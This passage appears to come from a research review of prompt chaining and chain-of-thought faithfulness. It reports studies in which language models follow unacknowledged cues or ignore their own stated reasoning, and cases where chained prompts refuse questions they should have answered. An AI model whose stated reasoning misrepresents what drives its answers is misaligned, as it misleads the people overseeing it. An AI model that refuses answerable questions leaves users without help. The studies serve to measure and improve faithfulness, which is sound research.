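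The scoring stage has a more basic flaw. It must check whether the extracts are unedited copies of the original text, but its prompt contains only the first stage's output, not the original. Like the checkers in the maths pipelines that were not given the problem, it can do little more than give a confidence score.

### When a wrong answer costs more than a refusal

A better-controlled comparison comes from outside law. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, gave six models multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, a general knowledge benchmark and a set of graduate science questions. The prompt stated what a right answer, a wrong answer and a refusal were worth. Suppose a right answer earns c points, a wrong one costs d points and a refusal earns nothing. A model that has probability p of being right should answer only if

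pc − (1 − p)d > 0, which means p > d / (c + d)

If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 8, the model should answer only when it is at least 89% sure. If a right answer earns 8 points and a wrong one loses 1, it should answer whenever it is at least 11% sure. A blind guess among four options is right 25% of the time, so under the second scoring rule the model should never refuse a four-option question.

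The task requires three skills: answering the question, estimating the chance that the answer is right, and weighing the odds. Wu and colleagues tested a "stepwise" prompt that lists all three in one call against a chain that gives each its own call. Only the division into calls differs between the two versions, a control that most of the legal studies lack. They averaged the results over three wordings of every prompt. The table gives the average scores of the six models with an 8-point penalty for each wrong answer. A score of 1 would mean that every answer was right.

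| Prompt | Medical exams | General knowledge | Graduate science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single call, no mention of risk | −0.62 | −0.41 | −3.66 |
| Single call with the three steps | −0.60 | −0.39 | −3.43 |
| Three separate calls | −0.16 | 0.01 | −1.31 |

Splitting the steps into separate prompts helped a lot, while listing them in one prompt had almost no effect. Still, on two of the three benchmarks the chain scored below 0, which is the score for refusing every question. When the penalty for a wrong answer was small relative to the reward for a right one, the chain did slightly worse than the plain prompt (0.76 against 0.80 on the medical exams, with 8 points for a right answer), because it kept refusing questions that it should have guessed at.

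The chain's first call uses exactly the same prompt as the plain version, so the chain improved the models' decisions about when to decline to answer, not their medical knowledge. The models could already do the necessary arithmetic. They refused 93% to 99% of the time when offered a gamble with no question attached, where taking part could only lose points, but they had refused only 6% to 42% of the time on the science questions with the same payoffs. In the chain, they wrote out the expected-value calculation far more often than with a single prompt.

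Passing less text between calls also helped. Wu and colleagues gave the confidence call either the chosen letter alone or the letter with the reasoning behind it. On the general knowledge questions, including the reasoning made the confidence estimates less accurate, and the final score was better without it in 10 of 12 comparisons. A plausible argument for option B may well make B look more likely to be correct than it is. Separate calls have an advantage here because they can leave out the earlier reasoning, which stays in the context of a single call.

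Two reasoning models showed the same pattern on the science questions. With the 8-point penalty, o3-mini scored −1.94 with the stepwise prompt and −0.52 with the chain, and DeepSeek-R1 scored −1.68 and −0.23. Both models are now well behind the frontier, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

### Planner, executor and critic

Passing work from one call to the next can also spread errors. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tested chains with three roles on multiple-choice questions. A planner proposes an answer, an executor sees the planner's output and solves the question, and a critic reviews the result. The calls are separate, but every stage also sees the question, so this is an open design. In the simple version, each stage passes on a one-letter answer. In the structured version, the handoff has a fixed format,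 and the system validates and records each stage's output.

The table shows accuracy in percent when one model is used for all three roles. Each cell lists the results for the single call, the simple chain and the structured chain, in that order.

| Model | School and entrance exams | Code problems | Formal logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43.7 → 57.4 → 77.2 | 69.3 → 73.2 → 89.0 | 67.5 → 71.5 → 71.4 |
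| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.2 → 89.0 → 89.7 | 53.5 → 61.4 → 97.6 | 79.5 → 79.6 → 79.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4 → 91.6 → 93.5 | 99.2 → 99.2 → 99.2 | 84.5 → 81.3 → 85.2 |

As predicted, chains helped most where the single call did badly. The gains there are very large, and they are close to zero where the single call did well. The logic questions are an exception, because GPT-4o had plenty of room to improve on them but gained only 4 points.

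Barrak counts a "repair" when a later stage corrects a wrong answer and a "harm" when it changes a right answer to a wrong one. Harm can be large in chains that mix models. On the code problems, Gemini alone was right 99.2% of the time. With Gemini as planner and executor and GPT-4o as critic, the simple chain was right only 71.7% of the time. Unless the executor did far worse than Gemini normally does, the critic must have replaced a right answer with a wrong one on about a quarter of the questions. With the structured handoff, the same models in the same roles reached 98.4%. A reviewer at the end of a chain doesn't reliably prevent errors if it is weaker than the stages it reviews and receives only an answer letter from them.

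### What a "direct answer" contains

The gain from chaining is the difference between the chained prompt's score and the single prompt's score, so it depends on both equally. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) looked at what models do when a prompt asks only for the answer. Of 20 published comparisons with a direct-answer condition, only 4 constrained the answer. In the other 16, the model could still reason in writing before answering.

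Models often show their working even when told not to. On school maths questions, Ariel and colleagues told 29 open-weight models to give only the final answer and not to show any working under any circumstances. The models still wrote more than 16 tokens a third of the time. Some of these longer answers only restated the question, but about two thirds of those on the two maths benchmarks contained reasoning.

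The forced baseline supplies the opening of the answer and allows the model at most 16 more tokens, whereas the requested baseline only asks for a direct answer. On questions from a competition maths benchmark where the requested "direct" answers were long, those answers were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 17.7% for forced answers and 46.9% for chain-of-thought answers. The requested baseline therefore already included much of the benefit of reasoning on these questions.

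A simple formula captures most of the distortion on maths. Let w be the share of requested answers that run long. If long answers score like chain-of-thought answers and short ones like forced answers, then

gain over the requested baseline ≈ (1 − w) × gain over the forced baseline

Qwen4-Max, the most accurate model tested, gained 16.0 points from chain-of-thought over its forced answers on the competition maths. With its reasoning mode off, it still wrote at length in 79% of its requested answers. The formula multiplies the remaining 21% by 16.0 to predict a gain of about 3.4 points over the requested answers, and the measured gain was 2.7. Someone who saw only the 2.7-point gain would conclude that the model hardly benefits from writing out its reasoning, but the gain was small because the model had already done so in most of the requested answers.

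Models differ in how often they do this, so the distortion also changes which of them seems to gain more. Switching the baseline reversed the order of about one in five pairs of models. It also reversed the apparent effect of showing a model five solved questions with only the final answers. On school maths, these examples appeared to lower accuracy by 5.7 points against the requested baseline but raise it by 2.9 against the forced one, because they taught the models to stop reasoning.

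Hidden reasoning is not equally likely to distort all older results. Kojima and colleagues ended their direct prompt with a cue such as "The answer is", which leaves the model little room to work through the problem, so hidden reasoning probably didn't distort their gains on arithmetic by much.

Ariel and colleagues tested chain-of-thought on maths, logic and Wikipedia questions, not chains or legal tasks. The problem also applies to chains, but it can bias the comparison in either direction. A test of whether written reasoning helps at all needs a baseline without any reasoning, and hidden reasoning in that baseline makes the gain look too small. To test whether separate calls help, the baseline has to write the same steps in one call. If it only returns a letter, the measured gain includes the benefit of writing anything down and looks too big.

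| Study | Where the steps are | What the single prompt asked for or allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Roegiest and Chitta | Separate calls | The chosen options only |
| Yu and colleagues, insider trading | One call | A complete chain of reasoning |
| Xie and colleagues | Apparently one call | A reply to the task description, with no steps |
| Wu and colleagues, risk | Separate calls | Reasoning first, in one version with the same three steps |
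| Barrak | Separate calls | Varied by model, from a few tokens to about a thousand |

In the last row, GPT-4o gained 33 points from the structured chain and Gemini gained 1. That may have less to do with chains than with the baselines, where Gemini had worked through the question and GPT-4o had not. GPT-4o's single call had a median cost of $0.0006 on the exam questions, and Barrak used a price of $0.02 per thousand output tokens. A typical answer therefore can't have been longer than 30 tokens, even if reading the question had cost nothing. The same calculation for Gemini allows about 1,100 tokens.

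In Roegiest and Chitta's comparison, the mismatch means that part of P4's gain over P1 could come from writing a summary, regardless of the number of calls. Their test with an explanation field is evidence against this, since the explanations made the single prompt perform worse. But if the model wrote each explanation after its chosen letter, the explanation could not have improved that choice.

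The effect of a better baseline in law also depends on whether legal questions benefit from written reasoning. A 2024 meta-analysis by Sprague and colleagues, *To CoT or not to CoT?*, found large gains from chain-of-thought mainly in maths and symbolic reasoning. Yu and colleagues summarise its gains as minimal or negative on tasks that draw on knowledge, common sense or "soft" reasoning. Hidden reasoning in the baselines could account for some of the small gains, but probably not all of them, because Ariel and colleagues also found a median gain of only 0.7 points on questions that combine facts from Wikipedia passages.

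Legal work includes both kinds of task. Calculating an inheritance share or a damages award is close to arithmetic, while deciding whether "problems in procurement of raw materials" counts as a utility failure depends on how people use words. On this evidence, extra reasoning steps should help more with the first kind than the second. Roegiest and Chitta's force majeure results fit this expectation, since P4 did no better than P1 and adding an exhaustive definition of "utility failure" raised exact match by only 2 to 3 points.

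The baseline problem will get harder to avoid because the flagship models of three leading developers can no longer be used with reasoning switched off. A single prompt to one of these models already involves some reasoning, so any further gain from a chain has to come from things only separate calls can do, such as hiding text from a later stage or starting again with a clean context.

### Accuracy without dependence

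Accuracy gains show only that the whole procedure produced more right answers, so they are not evidence of faithfulness, even with a carefully chosen baseline. The final answers may have come from the intermediate results, but accuracy could also have risen because the model had a second try at the question, because the prompt contained better definitions, or because the first call included the answer options and the model chose one at that stage.

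Accuracy and faithfulness can even move in opposite directions, as they did when Radhakrishnan and colleagues had separate calls answer sub-questions.

The stages in Barrak's mixed chains differ so much in ability that accuracy alone hints at whether one stage depends on another's output, which is rare. In the simple chain with two Gemini stages and GPT-4o as critic, GPT-4o received answers to the code problems that were almost always right, yet it finished at 71.7%, close to the 69.3% it scored alone, so it seems to have largely ignored them. On the exam questions, by contrast, it scored only 43.7% alone but 91.3% at the end of the chain, so it must mostly have accepted Gemini's answers. With Gemini in all three roles, the code score is 99.2%, which doesn't show whether the critic used the earlier answer or solved the problem again.

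## Experiments that answer sub-questions in separate contexts

To find out whether an answer depends on the steps before it, a researcher has to change something and see what happens to the answer. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did this in 2023, and their study is still the main experiment in favour of chaining. Its numbers are dated, since the model belonged to the Claude 1.3 generation, but its design is still useful because it compares separate calls with the same kind of steps inside one call and tests more than accuracy.

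The idea behind these experiments is older. *Factored Cognition*, a guide from the research non-profit Ought, describes breaking a complex reasoning task into many small, mostly independent ones. People can then supervise the steps instead of judging only the final result.

### Three ways to answer one question

One of the test questions was whether the band The Shins formed before the band Paramore, with "yes" and "no" as the options.

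With chain-of-thought, the model might write that The Shins formed in 1996 and Paramore in 2004, so the answer is yes. The model then receives a final prompt to choose the most likely option.

When decomposition happens in one call, the model writes a sub-question ("When was the band The Shins formed?"), answers it, writes the next one, and so on. This differs from chain-of-thought only in format. The original question, the options and anything else the user wrote are still in the model's context when it answers "1996".

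Factored decomposition uses the same kind of sub-questions but moves the answering elsewhere:

1. A splitting call receives the question and the options and lists sub-questions. A later sub-question can contain a placeholder for an earlier answer, as in "Who is the wife of [answer 1]?"
2. Each sub-question that is ready goes to a fresh call, which sees nothing of the original question. It returns "1996", for example, or "Unknown" if it can't tell.
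3. The splitting call receives the answers, fills in the placeholders and revises the remaining sub-questions. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the splitting call signals that it has enough.
4. A combining call receives the original question, the options and all the sub-questions with their answers, and picks an option.

### Truncation, mistakes and suggestions

The tests came from two other 2023 papers. Lanham and colleagues had found that models often keep their answer when someone tampers with their reasoning, and Turpin and colleagues had found that models follow cues in the prompt without mentioning them.

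In the truncation test, the researchers cut the reasoning off after each step, starting with no steps, and asked for the answer each time. If the model gives its final answer after only part of the reasoning, that answer probably didn't depend on the rest. The score is 0 if the model always gives the same answer with no reasoning as with all of it, and it rises as answers depend on more of the reasoning.

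In the mistake test, the model rewrote a randomly chosen step to include an error, then regenerated everything after that step and answered the question. The test was repeated for three different steps in each piece of reasoning. A changed answer is evidence that the model was using the reasoning.

The last kind of test biases the context. In one version, the user suggests that a wrong option is probably correct. In the other, the correct answer to every worked example in the prompt is option A. The researchers read samples of the reasoning and found essentially no mention of either cue, so any drop in accuracy caused by a cue suggests that it influenced the answers without being acknowledged in the reasoning.

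The experiments used 1,200 multiple-choice questions, 300 from each of four sets. Two sets suit decomposition because answering their questions requires several facts. The other two cover elementary science and common misconceptions.

| Measure | Chain-of-thought | Decomposition in one call | Factored decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Truncation score | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
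| Answers changed by a mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Points lost to a suggested wrong answer | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |
| Points lost when every example answer is A | 1.2 | 2.8 | −2.1 (a gain) |

The accuracy gap between the first two methods is too small to matter, but the drop to 81.8% is probably real. A prompt with worked examples and no reasoning scored 79.7%, so factored decomposition kept only about a third of the gain from chain-of-thought. Some of the loss came from sub-questions that made no sense on their own. The model sometimes repeated these sub-questions without fixing them.

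In other cases, the sub-answers didn't lead to any of the options. One question asked when to watch out for vampires, and the correct option was that vampires aren't real. The model instead answered the sub-questions from folklore in separate calls and concluded "during a new moon", which wasn't an option. It then chose "in dark places" in the call that combined the sub-answers.

The last row of the table doesn't show a clear difference between the methods. Radhakrishnan and colleagues attribute the 2.1-point gain to noise. They also excluded questions whose correct answer was A, which removed about half the questions from the two datasets with only two answer options.

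### Format or separate contexts?

Moving from chain-of-thought to decomposition in one call changes the format, and moving from there to factored decomposition changes the context each call receives. The measured effect of each change varies greatly between tests.

On the mistake test, most of the gain came from the decomposition format, which added 19.1 points, while separate contexts added another 4.9. On the truncation test, most of the gain came from separate contexts, which added 8.8 points, compared with 0.9 from the format. On the suggested-answer test, decomposition in one call lost 7.8 points more than chain-of-thought, but factored decomposition, which used separate contexts, lost 19.9 points less than decomposition in one call.

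So a question-and-answer format offers no protection against a misleading remark if the model can see the remark while it writes the answers. The prompt with worked examples and no reasoning lost 16.6 points, less than either method that reasons in one call. The paper's overall ranking places decomposition in one call above chain-of-thought, but this depends on rescaling and averaging the scores. For someone mainly worried about leading questions, chain-of-thought ranks higher.

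Factored decomposition is the least accurate of the three methods on clean questions, but the most accurate by about 8 points when the user makes a wrong suggestion. Subtracting each method's loss from its accuracy in the table leaves 72.6% for factored decomposition, 64.7% for chain-of-thought and 56.5% for decomposition in one call.

Two other experiments from 2023 also found that leaving text out of the call that does the checking helps, although they measured accuracy, not faithfulness. In *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) had a model draft a list, such as politicians born in New York, then write and answer questions to check it. Without checking, 17% of the listed names were right. Checking with the draft in the context raised this to 29%, and answering the questions in a separate call without the draft raised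 it to 36%. Using a separate call for each question gave 32%. On a harder set of lists, the last two versions scored 21% and 22%. Most of the benefit of separate contexts therefore seems to come from leaving out the draft, since isolating the questions from one another brought no consistent improvement.

*Factored Verification* (2023) split a summary into claims and checked each one for hallucinations. With ChatGPT, separate prompts were right 71.2% of the time, compared with 63.3% for a single prompt that wrote out and checked every claim. The advantage may shrink as models improve, since GPT-4 scored 76.2% with separate prompts and 75.5% with ordinary chain-of-thought.

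### Other explanations for the gains

Factored decomposition still lost 9.2 points to suggestions, which is unsurprising because the splitting and combining calls both see the user's remark. The instructions for the combining call make the results harder to interpret. They describe the sub-answers as correct and tell the model to "defer to them on all matters", while the other two methods only ask for the most likely answer given the text above. A model that follows this instruction will accept a planted mistake more often, and it may also give less weight to the user's remark. Decomposition in one call had no such instruction and still changed 28.7% of its answers, so deference can't explain the rise from 9.6%. But it could explain the further rise to 33.6%, and some unknown part of the results on truncation and suggestions.

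The planted mistakes also differed between methods. For chain-of-thought, the model had to alter a statement, which might contain a detail that doesn't matter. In a worked example about whether Michael Jackson was born in the United States, one step gives both his birthplace and his date of birth, and a wrong date would not affect the answer. For the two decomposition methods, the model had to put the mistake in the answer to a sub-question. If that answer is just "1996", changing it to "2006" reverses the final answer about The Shins. Short sub-answers may therefore make a mistake more likely to change the final answer without making the model any more dependent on its reasoning.

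With chain-of-thought, the model could also recover from an altered step. In one example, the altered step was that people who see a full moon turn into werewolves. Two steps later, the conclusion in the regenerated reasoning was that "nothing special happens", and the answer stayed the same. *RFEval* (2026) calls such repairs "silent corrections". An unchanged answer may mean that the model ignored its reasoning, or that it used the reasoning and corrected the mistake.

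Not every planted mistake should have changed the answer. The paper estimates that over two thirds of the altered samples contained errors that almost certainly should have. If that share was similar for each method, a model that fully depended on its reasoning would have changed at least 67% of its answers. Factored decomposition reached about half that rate, and chain-of-thought about a seventh. This comparison doesn't change the ranking of the methods, but even the best one kept many answers that its stated reasoning no longer supported.

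Some decompositions pass the mistake test even though their sub-answers explain nothing. In the worked examples for factored decomposition, the only sub-question for the Michael Jackson question is the question itself. A fresh call returns "yes", and the combining call repeats it. Changing the sub-answer to "no" will probably change the final answer, so the result looks faithful. In the contract example, the equivalent sub-question would be "Does this clause require consent to a change of control?" The final answer could depend entirely on the reply, and a lawyer would still learn nothing about how the model read the clause.

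Radhakrishnan and colleagues discount one of their most favourable results. In this test, users introduced themselves and their opinions before asking about philosophy, politics or language technology. A model that ignored those opinions would disagree with the user about half the time. The model disagreed in 14.7% of answers with factored decomposition, 4.7% with chain-of-thought, and 5.2% with decomposition in one call. But it often discussed the user's views openly in its reasoning, so its agreement wasn't hidden. It probably agreed less under factored decomposition because the sub-questions did not include enough information about the user.

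The suggested answers may have been lost in a similar way, which was useful. But losing information would be harmful if the user had mentioned a relevant fact, for example that a later amendment had removed the consent requirement.

The paper also covers only one model and four sets of general questions, none of them legal. For each output, the system generated five candidates and kept the one that a model of human preferences scored highest. Such a model may give higher scores to reasoning that agrees with the user, which would have made chain-of-thought more vulnerable to suggestions. The authors stress that they had no access to the model's true reasoning, and say that better tools for looking inside models could change their conclusions. In *Measuring and Improving the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, a summary for a wider audience, they express "very low confidence" that the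 loss of accuracy generalises.

### Evidence from newer models

No study appears to have repeated the truncation, mistake and suggestion tests on all three methods with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest comparison is by Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*. They rebuilt factored decomposition with their own prompts and ran it on three open models, using 100 questions designed to bring out social stereotypes.

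They measured faithfulness in two ways. For each fact in a question, such as a person's gender, they estimated how much changing it shifted the model's answers and how often the model's explanations credited it. The correlation between the two is 1 if the explanations give credit in proportion to influence. They also had another model predict the answers to altered questions, with and without the explanation. This second score is

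(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

which is the share of prediction errors that the explanation removes.

| Model | Correlation, ordinary prompt → factored | Share of errors removed, ordinary prompt → factored |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.780 → 0.825 | 0.006 → 0.033 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.733 → 0.781 | 0.054 → 0.093 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.622 → 0.717 | 0.102 → 0.027 |

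Five of the six changes are improvements, but all are small and the uncertainty ranges overlap. This evidence suggests that factored decomposition may help a little, but effects as large as those seen in 2023 are unlikely. The new prompts also kept the instruction to defer to the sub-answers.

Luo and colleagues object that a person's gender can still affect which sub-questions the splitting call produces. On Qwen3.5-27B, factored decomposition didn't reduce the number of hidden influences, meaning facts that affected answers much more than the explanations implied. They instead ask for an answer with an explanation, delete every fact that the model didn't cite as a reason, and ask again in a fresh context. In the contract example, this would delete the remark "We're fairly sure no consent is needed" unless the model had cited it. This method cut the number of hidden influences from 12 to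 6 on Qwen3.5-27B, but the number rose from 15 to 16 on Qwen3.5-9B, partly because that model's explanations varied more from run to run.

They also tested their method on questions with a suggested answer, but didn't run factored decomposition on those questions. Factored decomposition's most impressive result from 2023 therefore remains unchecked on newer models.

Other work on suggestions gives some reason to think that the benefit of separate contexts would hold up. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) put pressure on five reasoning models that handle images and text. On one reasoning-heavy task, restoring the reasoning a model had written without pressure recovered most of the answers it had got wrong by giving in. Separate contexts work on a similar principle. However, their advantage over chain-of-thought may be smaller now. In 2023, reasoning in one call made the accuracy loss larger,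 but *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) reports that reasoning reduces this kind of agreement with the user, while also masking it.

There is better evidence for the loss of accuracy. *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 1,433 questions that each require several facts. The models answered directly, worked through a fixed list of sub-questions in one call, or worked through the list in separate calls that did not include the original question. The researchers checked every list by hand, so badly chosen sub-questions can't explain a loss. The table shows simple averages over the six benchmarks for four of the models.

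| Model | Direct answer | Change with sub-questions in one call | Change with separate calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.9% | +10.7 | +14.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.2% | +11.5 | +11.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5% | +0.6 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 72.6% | +0.3 | −3.7 |

For the two strongest models, separate calls scored nearly 4 points below a single call with the same sub-questions, close to the 3.8-point gap in 2023. The similarity is partly coincidental, because the tasks differ and the single call here also had worked examples. This pipeline used the answer to the last sub-question as its final answer, so it had no combining call that could repair an error.

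Madhwal and colleagues suggest instead using the separate calls to check the model's direct answer. In the strongest models, a conflict between the direct answer and the decomposed one was a good sign that the direct answer was wrong. A system can therefore generate both answers and decline to respond when they conflict. This method detected errors better than the standard uncertainty measures the researchers compared it with.

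## Experiments that edit the intermediate result

Radhakrishnan and colleagues planted mistakes in a model's reasoning, but not every mistake should have changed the answer, so an unchanged answer was hard to interpret. Somov and colleagues avoid this problem in *Breaking the Chain* by choosing tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate result into the answer, so every edit implies exactly one correct new answer. For example, if a grade is the number of ticked boxes, unticking one box should lower the grade by one.

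They tested twelve open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run), with between 1.7 billion and 235 billion parameters, on four benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Task | Intermediate result | How it determines the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | Grade a student's chemistry answer | A rubric with each item marked true or false | The grade is the number of true items |
| AVeriTeC | Check a factual claim | A true/false checklist about the evidence | The checklist implies "supported" or "refuted" |
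| TabFact | Check a statement about a table | A query in a small formal language | The verdict is the result of the query |
| CRUXEval | Predict what a short Python function returns | A line-by-line trace of the variables | The return value follows from the trace |

Each test has three steps:

1. The model reads the input, writes the intermediate result and gives an answer.
2. The researchers edit the intermediate result. If it was right, they introduce an error. If it was wrong, they replace it with the correct version.
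3. They place the edited version at the start of the model's reply, followed by a cue such as "Final grade", and the model fills in the answer.

This is an open design because the original input stays in the prompt throughout. The steps are part of one reply rather than separate calls, but the output of the last call in an open pipeline can likewise follow either the input or a conflicting intermediate result.

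One RiceChem question gives the energies needed to remove the third, fourth and fifth electrons from silicon and asks why the fifth takes so much more. Qwen3-8B marked seven of the eight rubric items true for one student and gave a grade of 7. The researchers then changed one item from true to false and left the student's answer the same. That item was whether the student had correctly explained how potential energy relates to ionization energy. The model now gave a 6, as the edited rubric required.

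For another student, the model gave a 6. When Somov and colleagues put in the correct rubric, which had only two true items, the grade changed to 2. They rightly present this as a successful correction, but they also describe the model's original rubric as supporting a 6, when it has only four true items. The model's first grade therefore didn't match its own rubric.

### Agreement before and after the edit

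Let C(M) be the answer that the rule assigns to the intermediate result M. Y is the model's original answer, M* is the edited intermediate result, and Y* is the answer the model gives after the edit. The two main scores are

agreement = share of cases where Y = C(M)

strict agreement = share of cases where Y = C(M) and Y* = C(M*)

On three of the four benchmarks, the models' answers matched their own intermediate results but didn't follow the edit in about 18 to 23% of cases, averaged over the models. This share was smaller on TabFact, where the models' answers often disagreed with their own queries even before the edit.

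A gap of this size is weaker evidence of unfaithfulness than it looks, because strict agreement requires two successes where agreement requires one. Suppose a model always uses the intermediate result but applies the rule correctly only with probability p, independently each time. Its agreement is p, its strict agreement is p², and the gap is p(1 − p). Average agreement on the chemistry rubrics was 63%, which gives an expected gap of 23 points from careless counting alone. The measured gap was 18. (If the same rubrics are hard to count both times, the expected gap is smaller.)

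It therefore helps to look separately at how often a model followed the edited version. For two models, the table gives the percentages for agreement, edits followed, and strict agreement, in that order.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
| RiceChem (rubric) | 63 / 71 / 52 | 83 / 83 / 70 |
| AVeriTeC (checklist) | 72 / 41 / 31 | 45 / 12 / 10 |
| TabFact (query) | 28 / 49 / 19 | 66 / 77 / 56 |
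| CRUXEval (trace) | 55 / 35 / 30 | 74 / 16 / 15 |

On the rubrics, Qwen3-235B followed edited versions exactly as often as its own. Its strict agreement was 70%, close to the 69% that independent slips would produce (0.83²), so there is no sign that it ignored the rubric. On code, its strict agreement was 15%, while independent slips would produce 55%. The model therefore seems to use its intermediate result on the rubric task but ignore it on the code task.

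The checklist scores for Qwen3-235B are probably not meaningful. Its accuracy on that benchmark was 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing between two verdicts, and fell to 0% with stronger instructions. The scoring program most likely couldn't read many of its answers.

### Why a stronger model may follow edits less

In one of the code examples, a function adds 1 to its input and doubles the result. For an input of 3, it returns 8. The edit changes the intermediate value in the trace from 4 to 7, which implies an answer of 14. But the function is still in the prompt, so any model that can evaluate two lines of Python without writing out the steps can still get 8.

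On the code problems, the weaker model followed edited traces more often because it was less able to find the answer without them. Gemma-2 2B got 24% of the problems right and followed 35% of the edited traces, while Qwen3-235B got 71% right and followed 16%. On the rubrics, the large model followed the edits more often, at 83% compared with 36% for the small one. Grading an answer directly is hard (models that tried it without a rubric were right 27% of the time on average), so a rubric is useful even to a strong model, which also counts more accurately than a weak one.

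This fits the earlier prediction about tasks that a model can solve from the input alone. So edit tests on older or smaller models may make newer models seem more faithful than they are, at least on tasks that are easy for the newer models.

### Corrections and introduced errors

Models generally followed introduced errors more readily than corrections. This is surprising because a correction agrees with the input, while an introduced error contradicts it. If only the direct path from input to output mattered, corrections should be easier to follow.

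Part of the explanation may be that corrections go to harder cases. The researchers correct the intermediate result only where the model got it wrong, and introduce errors only where the model got it right. Whatever misled the model when it filled in the rubric is also still in the prompt when it gives the grade.

Selection of this kind can have a sizeable effect, as Pan and Pan (2026), in *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, found with arithmetic problems. They changed one value in the middle of each problem and checked whether the model reached the new correct answer. GLM-5.3 did so in 50.7% of 1,000 problems, but in 58.1% of those whose original version it had solved. The difference follows from an identity:

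difference = Cov(reaches the new answer, solved the original) / P(solved the original)

Cov is the covariance, which is positive when the two successes tend to occur together. By these figures, the model reached the new answer in about 43% of the problems it had originally got wrong, 15 points below the rate for those it had solved. The other three models that made mistakes also reached the new answer less often on problems they had originally got wrong, though for two the difference was within the margin of error.

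Pan and Pan changed the problem rather than the model's written reasoning, so their experiment can't establish what caused the pattern in *Breaking the Chain*. But it shows that comparing corrected errors with introduced ones is unreliable unless the cases are equally hard.

### Stronger instructions and preference training

The standard prompt doesn't mention that someone may have edited the intermediate result, so a model could reasonably treat a conflict with the input as its own mistake. In one version of the prompt, Somov and colleagues warned the model that the intermediate result might have changed and asked it to give that result priority over the input. In a more forceful version, they called the intermediate result "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and told the model that only compliance mattered.

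This helped only a little on average. The forceful version raised strict agreement by about 3 points on the rubrics and 6 on the fact-checking checklists. The effect varied widely between models. On the checklists, Qwen3-32B rose from 50% to 76%, while Qwen3-8B fell from 31% to 21%.

Preference training worked better, though not everywhere. It used pairs of responses to train the model to favour the one that followed the edited intermediate result over the one that kept the original answer. The table shows the change in percent for the two models trained this way.

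| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, strict agreement | Qwen3-8B, accuracy | Llama-3.1 8B, strict agreement | Llama-3.1 8B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RiceChem | 52 → 73 | 30 → 30 | 27 → 29 | 17 → 34 |
| AVeriTeC | 31 → 29 | 63 → 92 | 26 → 29 | 72 → 71 |
| TabFact | 19 → 26 | 46 → 79 | 17 → 18 | 46 → 76 |
| CRUXEval | 30 → 37 | 46 → 59 | 22 → 34 | 24 → 49 |

Only Qwen3-8B's gain on the rubrics is large. Llama's gain on code is less certain than it looks, because its score varied by about 14 points between training runs.

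After checklist training, Qwen3-8B's agreement with its own checklists rose from 72% to 93%, and its accuracy rose by 29 points. But it followed edits no better than before, so the gap between agreement and strict agreement grew from 41 to 64 points. Comparing verdicts with checklists is therefore not enough to judge whether such training worked.

Even a real gain on this test might not carry over to other tests of faithfulness. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three small models on one faithfulness measure at a time and checked the others. Four of the measures alter the written reasoning, as the truncation and mistake tests do. Training for one of these four improved another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one benchmark and 51 of 72 on a second, where chance would give 36.

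A different kind of measure checks whether a model's answer changes after the model is made to forget the knowledge behind a reasoning step. Training for this measure had more consistent benefits, improving the text-based measures in 47 of 55 comparisons. On this evidence, a model trained to follow edited rubrics may have learned to follow edits without necessarily learning to base its grades on an unedited rubric.

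### Handing the last step to a tool

In the most successful remedy, the model still writes the intermediate result (a rubric, checklist, query or trace), but then passes it to a tool, a small program that applies the rule and returns the answer. After an edit, whether the answer reflects the change depends only on whether the model passes on the edited version or its own.

Somov and colleagues tried this with eight models. In most combinations of model and benchmark, the gap between agreement and strict agreement fell below 3 points. The main exceptions were two small models on the rubrics, Gemma-2 2B (26 points) and Falcon-3 3B (18 points). Both had trouble turning a rubric into the list of true and false values that the tool needs. The smallest Llama model also failed on the code traces.

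With the tool, Qwen3-8B's gap on the checklists is close to zero, but the size of the improvement is less clear. In their discussion of the tool, Somov and colleagues put the gap without it at 63 points, while the model's scores elsewhere in the paper imply 41.

From this, they conclude that much of the failure on most tasks comes from the difficulty of applying the rule without a tool. On code, they conclude that capable models were bypassing the trace and working out the answer from the function. Both may be true, but the tool results alone can't distinguish between them, because the tool does the computation for the model, which then only has to copy the result, and also stops the model from bypassing the intermediate result.

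In the code example, the only step left after the edited line is to double 7. A model that solves 71% of these problems can surely do that, so bypassing is a much better explanation there. On TabFact, the model has to run a query over a whole table in one go, which is hard, and models' answers often failed to match even their own queries, so difficulty with the computation is a plausible explanation.

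A third problem with the checklists may be that the model doesn't know the rule for turning the items into a verdict. The rubric instructions define the grade as the number of true items, but the checklist instructions only require the verdict to be "based on the filled checklist", so the model has to infer the rule from the worked examples. The tool has the rule built in, so some of the improvement on this benchmark could come from the model no longer having to guess it. A cleaner test would be to give the model the rule and the edited checklist, without the claim or the evidence. If the model then gave the right verdict, its failure with the evidence present would have to be a bypass of the checklist.

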